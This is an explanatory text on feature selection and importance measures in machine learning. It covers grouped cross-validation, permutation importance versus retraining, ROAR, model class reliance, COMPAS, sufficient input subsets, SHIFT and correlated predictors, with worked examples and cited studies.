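RFECV scores classifiers by accuracy unless the analyst chooses another measure. Switching to log-loss would show that both clinical signs are informative, but it would not lead to the spurious predictor being removed any sooner. Removing S from the set of three would raise the log-loss to 0.374, a far larger increase than removing A or B would cause.

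### Splitting by site, scanner or person

Random folds leave S's spurious association with the outcome in both the training and test cases, so backward elimination would keep S even with more patients, nested folds and log-loss in place of accuracy.

Grouped cross-validation keeps all the cases from one source in the same fold, so the model is never tested on a source it was trained on. The source could be a hospital, a scanner or a person with several X-rays. If a person's X-rays are in both the training and test folds, a model can score well by recognising that person's anatomy. Grouping by person prevents this, and grouping by hospital prevents a model from scoring well by recognising marks that identify a hospital it was trained on.

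Alam, Reinhart and Napolitano (2026), in *Building Envelope Inversion by Data-driven Interpretation of Ground Penetrating Radar*, ran RFE with both random and grouped folds. They scanned the basement walls of a house with a handheld radar. At each position along the wall, the radar recorded a trace of 655 signal readings, which served as the predictors. Their tasks included detecting studs (the timber posts inside the wall) and telling interior walls from exterior ones. They used a random forest and removed five readings at a time.

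For the random folds, they divided the traces from two scans into five folds. Neighbouring traces in a scan come from almost the same spot, so a model could be trained on one trace and tested on the next. For the grouped folds, they used four scans and kept each scan within a single fold. They then tested the selected readings on other scans from the same house.

| Task | Folds | Scans used | Cross-validated accuracy | Accuracy on other scans |
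|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studs | random | 2 | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Studs | grouped | 4 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Wall type | random | 2 | about 100% | 78% or 82% |
| Wall type | grouped | 4 | 92% | 85% |

(For wall type with random folds, Alam and colleagues report 78% in one place and 82% in another.)

Random folds overestimated accuracy on other scans by 2.9 points for studs and by about 20 points for wall type. With grouped folds, the gaps were 0.3 and 7 points. The grouped models were also more accurate on other scans, but this cannot be credited to grouping alone, because they trained on twice as many scans. Grouping did not consistently shrink the best set of readings, which grew from 95 to 440 for studs and fell from 315 to 95 for wall type.

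The gap was probably so large for wall type because the random folds used only one interior and one exterior scan. Anything peculiar to either scan, such as an object behind the wall, then predicted wall type perfectly in both the training and the test folds. Grouping by scan removes this shortcut, but it would not detect reliance on a peculiarity of the whole house, since every scan came from the same house.

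Grouping can also change which predictors are kept. Suppose the analyst of the four-predictor data trains the model on patients who had the portable scanner and tests it on the rest, then does the reverse. S now has the same value for every patient in the training set, so the model can't learn from it. Its proxy, P, doesn't help either, so removing both doesn't lower accuracy. If the analyst then removes A or B, accuracy falls to 10%, because the model gives every patient the diagnosis that was more common in training, which is the less common one in the test group. The elimination therefore keeps only A and B.

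That final model's accuracy is 67.2%, although A and B reach 80.0% in the full population. Accuracy drops because the split puts 90% of the sick patients in one group and 90% of the healthy ones in the other. Grouped accuracy can therefore be too low an estimate for a clinic with a more ordinary mix of patients, even when the split leads to a better choice of predictors.

In nested cross-validation, the inner folds determine how many predictors to keep, so they need the same grouping as the outer folds. If the analyst groups only the outer folds, they may learn that the model does badly at a new hospital, but the selection will still favour predictors that work at the old ones.

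Grouping only helps if the spurious association differs between groups. If every hospital in the data uses portable scanners for its sickest patients, S will predict the diagnosis just as well at the held-out hospital, and backward elimination will keep it.

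## What the trained model uses and what a retrained model needs

After the starting point, each accuracy on an elimination curve comes from a new model, which can compensate for the removed predictor by using the remaining ones differently. The curve therefore shows how well the learning method can do without the predictor, not how much the original model, which a hospital may already be using, depends on it.

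The importance scores in RFE have the same limitation. If the analyst starts from the original model, the scores from the first round describe that model, but the scores from every later round describe the retrained models that replace it.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Let f be the trained model and acc(f) its accuracy on new cases. Fixed-model ablation masks or shuffles a predictor and leaves f as it is. The most common version is permutation importance. The analyst shuffles column j, so that each patient gets some other patient's value, and runs f on the altered table:

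permutation importance of j = acc(f) − acc(f with column j shuffled)

Shuffling a column keeps its share of "yes" values the same but breaks its connection with the diagnosis and the other columns.

Drop-and-retrain deletes column j and trains a new model, f₋ⱼ, on the columns that remain:

drop-and-retrain loss of j = acc(f) − acc(f₋ⱼ)

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this kind of comparison "algorithm reliance", because the two models have only the training algorithm in common. They point out that it does not measure how much either model relies on the predictor. For a single model, they define "model reliance" as the model's error after shuffling the predictor divided by its original error. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error.

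### How the ranking reverses in the example

In the four-predictor example, f is the majority vote of A, B and S, with an accuracy of 92.8%. After shuffling, S matches the diagnosis in half of all cases. A and B are both right in 64% of cases, and there the majority vote is right regardless of S. They differ in 32% of cases, where the shuffled S decides the vote and is right half the time, so the accuracy is 64% + 16% = 80.0%. If the analyst shuffles A instead, B and S are both right in 72% of cases and differ in 26%, so the accuracy is 72% + 13% = 85.0%. The accuracies after retraining are those from the first round of trial removals.

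| Predictor | Accuracy after shuffling | Loss (points) | Accuracy after retraining | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80.0% | 12.8 | 91.5% | 1.28 |
| A (same for B) | 85.0% | 7.8 | 90.0% | 2.8 |
| P | 92.8% | 0 | 92.8% | 0 |

By permutation importance, the scanner matters more than either clinical sign. By drop-and-retrain, it matters less than half as much as either of them.

The order reverses because the retrained model uses P in place of S, which recovers 11.5 of the 12.8 points. A has no proxy, so retraining without it recovers only 5.0 of the 7.8 points. If the table did not include P, the ward code, S would score 12.8 points on both measures and the order would not reverse. Backward elimination reaches that situation in its second round, after removing P.

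If retraining finds the best possible model, the drop-and-retrain loss cannot exceed the permutation importance. Shuffling a column in effect turns the model into a rule that uses the other predictors and a random number, and no such rule can beat the best rule that uses the other predictors alone. With limited data, retraining may find a model worse than this best rule, or one better than the original model f if the deleted column was only adding noise.

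Now suppose that another hospital uses the majority vote of A, B and P, which is right in 91.5% of cases. Shuffling S does not change this model's accuracy, while shuffling P lowers it by 11.5 percentage points. An analyst who runs backward elimination on the same table will still get the same curve and remove P first, even though this model depends on P most. This is because the curve depends on the data and the learning method, not on which model the hospital has installed.

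### Unfamiliar combinations of inputs

Permutation importance tests the model in question and needs no further training, but shuffling produces patients unlike any in the training data. S and P agree for 95% of patients before shuffling and only 50% after. This drop in agreement doesn't matter for a majority vote that ignores P. But a more flexible model that uses both columns may have learned very little about patients whose scanner and ward code disagree, who would make up half of the shuffled test set.

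*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on artificial data, where they knew how much each predictor mattered. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten predictors plus a little noise. Five predictors had a weight of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated (0.9). With 2,000 cases, random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated predictors above the other three, and often above a predictor with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked all ten correctly. When the predictors were all independent, all three methods gave the right order.

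A smaller simulation shows how the error arises. Only x₁ affected the outcome, but x₂ was correlated with x₁, so the training cases lay along a diagonal when the two were plotted against each other. Shuffling x₂ moved many cases into the empty corners of the plot. A random forest has no training data there, so each tree bases its prediction on cases from one end of the diagonal, and in some trees the value of x₂ determines which end. The forest's prediction then changes with x₂, which makes an irrelevant predictor look important. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data gave widely different predictions in the corners.

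*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) concludes in its subtitle that "variable importance requires at least one more model". The extra model can be a retrained version of the original, or a model of how the predictor depends on the other predictors, from which the analyst draws realistic replacement values.

Hooker and Mentch also compared methods on real hourly bicycle rental records with 14 predictors. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining the random forest, but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. They present this as a warning about shuffling. However, the four-predictor example shows that the two measures can differ this way without any extrapolation, if the retrained model uses a substitute predictor. We can't tell from the bicycle data alone whether extrapolation or substitution explains the difference.

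An audit sometimes needs to test the model on unfamiliar combinations of features. At a clinic that uses the portable scanner for every patient, S is unrelated to the diagnosis. If half of the clinic's patients are sick, the majority vote of A, B and S will be right in 80.0% of cases there, the same as its accuracy after shuffling. Pregnant men are a poor test because the model will never be used on them, but mismatched scanners and ward codes may be common at the next hospital.

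### What retraining changes

Retraining avoids extrapolation because both models receive only real patients' data. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) developed retraining into a statistical method called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" means predictor), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. The analyst fits a model on one part of the data, refits it without predictor j, and measures how much the error on new cases increases. The method works with any learning algorithm, and its result is meaningful even if the model poorly describes how the data arose. It gives one difference in error per test case, so the analyst can test whether the typical difference is above zero.

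*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes the average over the whole population as

LOCO(j) = E[ loss of μ₋ⱼ − loss of μ ]

where μ is the full model and μ₋ⱼ the model without predictor j. Up to scaling, this is a general version of the R² of ordinary regression, which is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors explain. LOCO therefore measures how much information a column adds to the others, which is a property of the data and not of any one hospital's model.

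If the learning method selects its own predictors, leaving one out can also change which others it selects. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that the sets selected with and without it may differ by much more than that one predictor.

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) also objects that LOCO measures each predictor's marginal contribution and misses the value of a group. In the four-predictor example, the losses from removing S and P separately add up to 1.28 points, but the loss from removing both together is 12.8 points.

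In *Feature Selection on Lyme Disease Patient Survey Data*, Vendrow, Haddock and colleagues (2020) used 215 survey answers to predict how much patients with persistent Lyme disease had improved after antibiotics. One question asked about the patient's current treatment. When they dropped each answer in turn and retrained an SVM, this question ranked 191st of 215. Its average rank was 31st on four other measures that looked at one answer at a time. The survey put its detailed questions about antibiotics only to patients who were taking them, so a blank in any of those columns already showed that a patient was not. The low rank correctly reflects that the SVM did not need the current treatment column, but it does not mean that current treatment is unrelated to improvement.

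### The remove-and-retrain benchmark

Researchers who study image classifiers have also argued about whether to retrain a model after removing some of its inputs. Many methods map which pixels matter to a neural network's decision, and a common way to check a map is to blank out the pixels it marks as important and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) argues that this check can't distinguish accuracy lost because information was removed from accuracy lost because the blanked-out images are unlike those the network was trained on. The paper's alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks out the marked pixels in the training images as well, then trains a new network from scratch.

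They showed how large the confusion can be by blanking out 90% of the pixels at random in ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| trained and tested on complete images | 76.68% |
| trained on complete images, tested with 90% of pixels blank | 0.5% |
| trained and tested with 90% of pixels blank | 63.53% |

With only a tenth of the pixels left, the network's accuracy fell by 76 points without retraining, and retraining recovered 63 of them. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the original network was trained on. Under ROAR, several popular methods for finding important pixels did no better than choosing pixels at random.

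Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one whose importance map they are checking. They defend the method by arguing that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the inputs were not useful to the model or other inputs carried the same information. In the second case, accuracy should drop sharply once the last inputs carrying that information are removed.

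Both inferences can fail for a particular model. The model at the hospital that uses A, B and P ignores S, but removing S from the full table and retraining lowers the best possible accuracy by 1.28 points. Removing P does not lower it, even though the same model depends heavily on P. *GANMEX* (2020) raises the same problem more generally. Because ROAR tests a series of retrained models, its results are more about the key features of the dataset than about one trained network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry the importance maps are, and recommends more caution in using it to compare methods.

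These objections matter less for ROAR, which is meant to compare ways of ranking pixels, than they would for an audit. The ImageNet figures are also an extreme case, because blanking out 90% of an image changes it far more than shuffling one column changes a patient's record.

### Model class reliance

The models at the two hospitals differ in accuracy by only 1.28 points, but one relies heavily on the scanner and the other not at all. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the whole range of reliance on a feature among models that predict about equally well. They call such a collection of models a Rashomon set.

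The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear models, a reference model f_ref, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model g in the class for which

error(g) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε

Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set. If the top of the interval is low, no good model relies much on the predictor, and the analyst can discard it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class has to rely on it.

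Suppose the reference is the majority vote of A, B and S, and the set contains every possible classifier whose accuracy is at most 1.5 points (ε) below it. Reliance on a feature is measured here as the points of accuracy lost when that feature is shuffled, a difference that Fisher and colleagues note works much like their ratio. For S, the range starts at or below zero, because the vote of A, B and P is in the set, and extends to at least 12.8. For A, it starts no lower than 1.3, because every model in the set is right in at least 91.3% of cases and none can exceed 90.0% once A is shuffled. Some models in the set therefore don't rely on the scanner (S), but all of them rely on the clinical sign (A).

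Drop-and-retrain is closely related to the bottom of the range. The set includes a model that doesn't use S only if the tolerance is at least 1.28 points, which is the drop-and-retrain loss for S. For A, the tolerance must be at least 2.8 points.

The interval covers many models without showing where the audited model falls, and it depends on the analyst's choice of model class and tolerance. Fisher and colleagues give ways to compute it for linear models and for kernel methods, a family of flexible regressions, but they describe computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

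Model reliance uses shuffling, so impossible combinations of inputs can affect it too. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged this and offered a version that swaps values only between cases that match on the other predictors. Rudin later co-wrote a paper that goes further, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). It calls methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed and proposes restricted alternatives, including a conditional form of model reliance.

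### The COMPAS case

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, officials ask defendants 137 questions after arrest, and COMPAS converts the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10.

Dressel and Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that a linear model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the two-predictor model's accuracy as 67%, and IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* gives 65.2% for COMPAS.

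Dressel and Farid trained a new linear model, so their result shows that age and previous convictions are enough to match COMPAS's accuracy, not that COMPAS ignores the other questions. Two models that are right 67% and 65.2% of the time could disagree about 67.8% of defendants if they never made a mistake about the same person. Route Fifty reports that a team led by Rudin had matched COMPAS with a short set of rules based on age, sex and previous convictions. Equal accuracy therefore can't reveal which predictors COMPAS uses, because the rules would imply that it uses sex and the linear model would imply that it doesn't.

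Researchers have to study COMPAS's scores to learn about COMPAS itself. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula. They found that the score does not seem to depend linearly on age, although the tool's creator had stated that it did. The news organisation ProPublica had also assumed a linear relationship when it concluded that the scores depended on race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted a nonlinear age component, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. That age component is their hypothesis, so the result undermines ProPublica's argument but does not prove that race plays no part.

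Fisher and colleagues studied the same question using model class reliance. They trained models on records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, whereas Dressel and Farid had predicted reoffending itself. The predictors were age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. They calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex and still predict the scores well.

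They concluded that race, sex and potential proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without the COMPAS formula. Even so, the result is better evidence about COMPAS than the accuracy of a two-predictor substitute, because the models had to reproduce the tool's own scores.

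### Choosing a measure

To find out how a hospital's current model would perform if the scanner stopped being informative, the analyst should keep the model fixed and change the values in the scanner column. Shuffling them is enough if the altered records resemble patients the hospital might see. Otherwise, the analyst needs to use realistic replacement values.

Drop-and-retrain directly measures whether the hospital's next model could do without the scanner column, and performance falls by 1.28 points. To get a model that makes no use of the scanner even through a proxy, the analyst has to remove the ward code as well, and performance falls by 12.8 points. Backward elimination suits this kind of planning, as long as the analyst records which columns each retrained model still has.

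Model class reliance is useful when the analyst cannot run the model on altered records, as with COMPAS, or when the hospital has not yet chosen a model and wants to know whether every good candidate would depend on the scanner.

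## Removing inputs from a fixed model

Backward elimination can also be run without retraining, so every score describes the original model. The analyst hides the inputs of a single case, such as one patient's record or one photograph, one at a time and records the model's output. The result applies only to that case, because an input that determines one patient's diagnosis may have no influence on another's.

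### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, turned this idea into a method for explaining single decisions. A sufficient input subset is a small set of inputs that is enough for the model to reach the same decision when all the others are hidden. To hide an input, the analyst masks it, which means replacing its value with a neutral one, usually the average over the data. If f is the model's confidence in the decision and τ is a threshold, a set K of visible inputs is sufficient when

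f(case with everything outside K masked) ≥ τ

The search has five steps:

1. Mask each visible input in turn, record the model's confidence, and restore the input.
2. Mask for good the input whose masking left the confidence highest.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until every input is masked, and note the order.
4. Restore the inputs in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored inputs are the first sufficient subset.
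5. Mask that subset and restore all the other inputs. If the confidence is still at least τ, repeat the search on them to find another subset. Otherwise stop.

The four-predictor example uses the earlier logistic regression, which gives S the most weight and ignores P, with a threshold of 85%. For a patient with both clinical signs and a portable scan, the model gives a 99.3% probability of disease. Masking P changes nothing, and then masking A, B, and S in turn lowers the probability to 97.3%, 90.0%, and 50%. Restoring S alone returns it to 90.0%, so the scanner is the first sufficient subset. With S masked, A and B together give 94.1%, so they form a second sufficient subset. P alone gives only 50%, so the search ends.

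At the hospital whose model uses A, B and P, the same patient's subsets are the ward code alone (86.0%) and the two signs together. The method therefore distinguishes two models with the same elimination curve.

The order of removal differs for a patient with a portable scan but neither sign. The first model gives this patient a 64% probability of being healthy, and masking the scanner raises it to 94.1%, so the scanner is removed first. Describing the whole model requires combining many cases. The first model reaches 85% confidence for 90% of patients, and S alone is sufficient for all of them. The two signs are sufficient without S for only 58% of patients.

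Stopping as soon as the confidence falls below the threshold can keep more inputs than necessary, because the confidence may recover as masking continues. When Carter and colleagues masked pixels in a handwritten 9, using a threshold of 0.7, the network's confidence fell below the threshold and then rose again. Stopping at the first fall would have kept a large set of pixels with a confidence of 0.700. Masking the whole image and then restoring pixels, starting with the last ones masked, gave a much smaller set with a confidence of 0.704. Such a dip can occur when inputs work in combination. For instance, half a pen stroke might look like part of another digit until the rest of the stroke is masked.

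The procedure guarantees that masking any one more input in a subset would lower the confidence below the threshold. The subset may not be the smallest possible, because the search is greedy, like other forms of backward elimination.

Carter and colleagues also compared two kinds of neural network that were about equally accurate on handwritten digits. A subset of pixels that was sufficient for one was typically insufficient for the other. One network recognised a 4 mainly from strokes in a small part of the image, while the other used pixels spread across the whole digit, a difference that could not be seen from their accuracies.

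### Overinterpretation

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known use of the method. It defines overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. One of its examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside spots they already suspected. Backward elimination can reveal this reliance if the pixels showing the ruler are enough on their own to produce the classifier's prediction.

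The study used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet. An ImageNet picture at the size used has 89,401 pixels, so finding one subset by masking pixels one at a time would mean running the network about 4 billion times. A faster version uses the gradient to estimate, for all pixels at once, how masking each would change the network's confidence. It then masks the 100 pixels estimated to matter least and recalculates the gradient, repeating this for about 900 rounds. Running the network on the resulting subsets confirms that they are still sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary.

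On CIFAR-10, three networks needed on average 2.2% to 2.5% of an image, or about 25 pixels, to be at least 99% confident. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of an image on average to be 90% confident. Many of those pixels lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table in an image of a pizza, or in the sky in an image of a traffic light.

Part of the CIFAR-10 result comes from overconfidence. When Carter and colleagues recalibrated the networks so that their confidence better matched their accuracy, one network's average subset grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, and the number of test images it classified with 99% confidence fell from 9,048 to 23. The other two networks changed much less, and the subsets still looked meaningless.

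Four volunteers classified 100 of these CIFAR-10 images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with high confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, the volunteers were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see whole images. With half the pixels visible, they were right 68.2% of the time.

Carter and colleagues tested whether the patterns were in the data or were specific to one network. They kept only the last pixels to survive the elimination in every training and test image, blanked out the rest, and trained new networks on these images. They compared the results with those from images whose pixels were kept at random.

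| Training images | Test images | CIFAR-10, 5% of pixels kept (ResNet18) | ImageNet, 10% of pixels kept (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | complete | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| complete | surviving pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| complete | random pixels | 10.1% | 0.75% |
| surviving pixels | surviving pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| random pixels | random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

They concluded that the surviving pixels carry real statistical signals that generalise from the training images to the test images, and that any network trained for accuracy may learn them. If so, replacing the network would not solve the problem, because the new one could learn the same signals.

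The second row supports the claim about the model, because the original network classifies the surviving pixels almost as well as complete images. The fourth row is weaker evidence about the data than it seems, because the choice of pixels can itself carry information. The elimination keeps the pixels that best support the class the original network predicted, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from the selection of pixels. In the same study, ResNet20, a smaller network, reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on complete images but 94.9% when trained on pixels chosen by ResNet18. The chosen pixels probably passed on the larger network's predictions, since ResNet20 is unlikely to have learned more from a twentieth of each image than from all of it. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class to avoid revealing the true one, but for ResNet18 the two agree about 95% of the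 time.

Random pixels avoid this problem. As in the remove-and-retrain benchmark, a small share of them held enough information to classify most of the images. But pixels scattered across a picture also sample the object, so this information isn't necessarily spurious. Patterns that people can't read may also still work when the model is used. These accuracies don't show whether they do, because both test sets came from the same sources as the training images.

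The location of the surviving pixels also depends on the search. For ResNet20, they clustered along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images because of how the program broke ties, and they moved towards the centre when ties were broken randomly. The gradient version also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, so the pixels it found along the borders of ImageNet pictures should be interpreted with some caution. Carter and colleagues point out that every subset is sufficient whichever search finds it. However, the network may not depend on that subset when it classifies the whole image.

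These experiments are several years old, and nearly all the networks were convolutional designs from the mid-2010s. A vision transformer, a newer type of image model, gave similar-looking subsets in the few published examples.

### Masked values and unfamiliar inputs

Like shuffling, masking can produce cases unlike any in the training data. For a yes/no predictor, the average may lie halfway between "yes" and "no", a value no patient has. A logistic regression handles this well, because a value of zero removes the predictor from the sum. But a decision tree that splits at the midpoint would send every masked patient down the same branch, so masking the scanner would treat all patients as having had a portable scan, or all as not having had one.

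Carter and colleagues compared replacing removed inputs with the average and with values drawn at random from other cases. Both changed predictions by roughly the same amount. They preferred the average because it gives the same answer every time and takes less computation. Zeros affected predictions more than the average did, which suggests that zeros carried information for the networks. In the image study, zero was the average because the pixel values were centred.

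With text, the analyst can delete a word outright, but what remains is often not a sentence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. After they reduced the question to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

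The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a text, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The shortened inputs averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words, depending on the task. The shortening kept the models' predictions the same by design, but people did much worse on the shortened inputs. Their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. On questions about texts, a score measuring how much their answers overlapped with the correct ones fell from 80.6 to 31.7. People had little preference between a shortened input and one with the same number of words kept at random.

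Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence. Nobody had trained the model to be unsure about fragments, so its confidence stayed high when the question no longer made sense. The result therefore doesn't show that the model answers questions about Tesla by looking for "did". When they trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs, accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, but the average length of a shortened reading-comprehension question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The surviving set thus depends partly on how a model treats inputs it would never receive in use.

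The early removals are more informative because the input is still close to a real one. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". The paragraph gave the practice sites of both teams, so the shortened question had no single answer, but the model kept its answer and its confidence. An auditor can check this fault directly by asking about the other team.

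### Removing features inside a network

The same approach works on the quantities a network computes internally. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing input words, single dimensions of the numerical vectors that represent words, or hidden units to see how the model's decisions change. However, a single hidden unit usually responds to many unrelated things, so an auditor can't tell whether the model should use it.

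Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore worked with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal activity of the first as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

activity = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. At any moment, f is zero for most features. People find these features easier to interpret than single units. The error term, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activity, remains uninterpreted.

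Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and list the features with large effects.
2. Read the texts that activate each listed feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero permanently.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

Ordinary backward elimination removes the inputs that contribute least, whereas SHIFT removes features that contribute a lot, based on a person's judgement. SHIFT can therefore remove a spurious feature even when that feature improves accuracy.

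Marks and colleagues tested this on short professional biographies, using Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so accuracy on that data could not show whether the classifier relied on gender or profession. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

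| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Further training on the biased data could have made the model rely on gender again through the remaining features, but agreement with gender stayed close to the 50% expected by chance.

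*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy to validate the method. It reports that removing only the 10 features closest to the input words gave 85.6% accuracy, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier, without a sparse autoencoder, gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group. Those two figures came from an earlier layer of the model than the one Marks and colleagues had used. At their layer, deletion gave 86.5% overall.

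The removal worked in the original test, and the post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, but SHIFT's advantage over simpler methods remains unproven. To delete words, the analyst must already know that gender is the problem, whereas reading through the influential features could reveal a correlation that nobody suspected. That advantage would matter most for spurious signals that no list of words can capture. The post mentions promising results on more complex datasets in 2025 work, but describes those settings as still fairly artificial.

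The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still presents SHIFT as a way to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) instead train additional components, each tied to a type of evidence such as visual appearance, which written instructions can strengthen or weaken. They add these components to a frozen model, so adjusting them does not directly test what the original model relied on.

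## Why correlated predictors mislead importance scores

A predictor's importance score depends on which other predictors are in the table. In the four-predictor example, the ward code (P) has a weight of zero in the logistic regression when the scanner (S) is included. If the analyst deletes S and retrains, P's weight rises to ln(0.86/0.14), or 1.82, higher than the 1.39 for each clinical sign. P matches the diagnosis in 86% of cases either way. A low score can therefore mean that a predictor is uninformative or that another predictor carries the same information.

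### Permutation importance in an additive model

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out how correlation affects permutation importance when each predictor makes a separate contribution to the outcome:

Y = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + ε

Y is the number to be predicted, such as the length of a hospital stay. Xⱼ is predictor j, fⱼ(Xⱼ) is its contribution, and ε is noise that averages zero whatever the predictors' values. Error here means the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If the model has learned the true contributions, the permutation importance of predictor j is

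I(Xⱼ) = 2 × Var[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Before shuffling, the model's only errors are the noise. After shuffling column j, each error is the noise plus the change in the prediction. The noise is unrelated to that change, so the average squared error rises by the average squared change. The other predictors contribute the same as before, so the change is the difference between fⱼ at the patient's own value and fⱼ at a value taken from another patient. These are two independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the variance of fⱼ.

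Correlation doesn't appear in this formula. It matters because it affects how large a contribution the model learns for each predictor.

### How the score shrinks

To calculate the effect, Gregorutti and colleagues assume that the predictors and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution. The best prediction is then a weighted sum of the predictors, where αⱼ is the weight on predictor Xⱼ. If the predictors are standardised to variance 1, Xⱼ has importance 2αⱼ².

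Now take p predictors, each pair of which has correlation c. Each predictor has the same covariance t with the outcome. (Covariance is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means, and it equals the correlation when both have a variance of 1.) By symmetry, all p predictors get the same weight α. A predictor's covariance with the outcome comes from its own contribution, plus c times the contribution of each of the other p − 1:

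t = α + (p − 1)cα = α(1 − c + pc)

Solving for α and putting it into the importance formula gives

I(Xⱼ) = 2 × (t / (1 − c + pc))²

The value of t measures how informative a predictor is on its own. The score's denominator grows with both the correlation and the number of correlated predictors, so the score falls even though t stays the same.

Gregorutti and colleagues illustrate this with two closely correlated predictors (t = 0.7, c = 0.9). The table also has four predictors with t = 0.6 that are independent of the rest, and six irrelevant ones.

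| Predictor | t | Importance with both twins present | Importance after removing one twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each twin | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Each independent predictor | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Each irrelevant predictor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who keeps the top four predictors in the first ranking discards both twins, the two most informative predictors in the table. The outcome has a variance of 2. The best model explains 1.96 of it with both twins, 1.93 with one and 1.44 with neither. Removing the first twin therefore barely reduces the explained variance, but removing the second reduces it by a further 0.49, about a quarter of the outcome's variance. RFE avoids the mistake here because it recomputes the scores after removing the first twin.

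Larger groups make the problem worse. With t = 0.7, c = 0.5 and an outcome variance of 1, the formula gives:

| Predictors in the group | Importance of each | Sum of their importances | Variance the group explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 82% |
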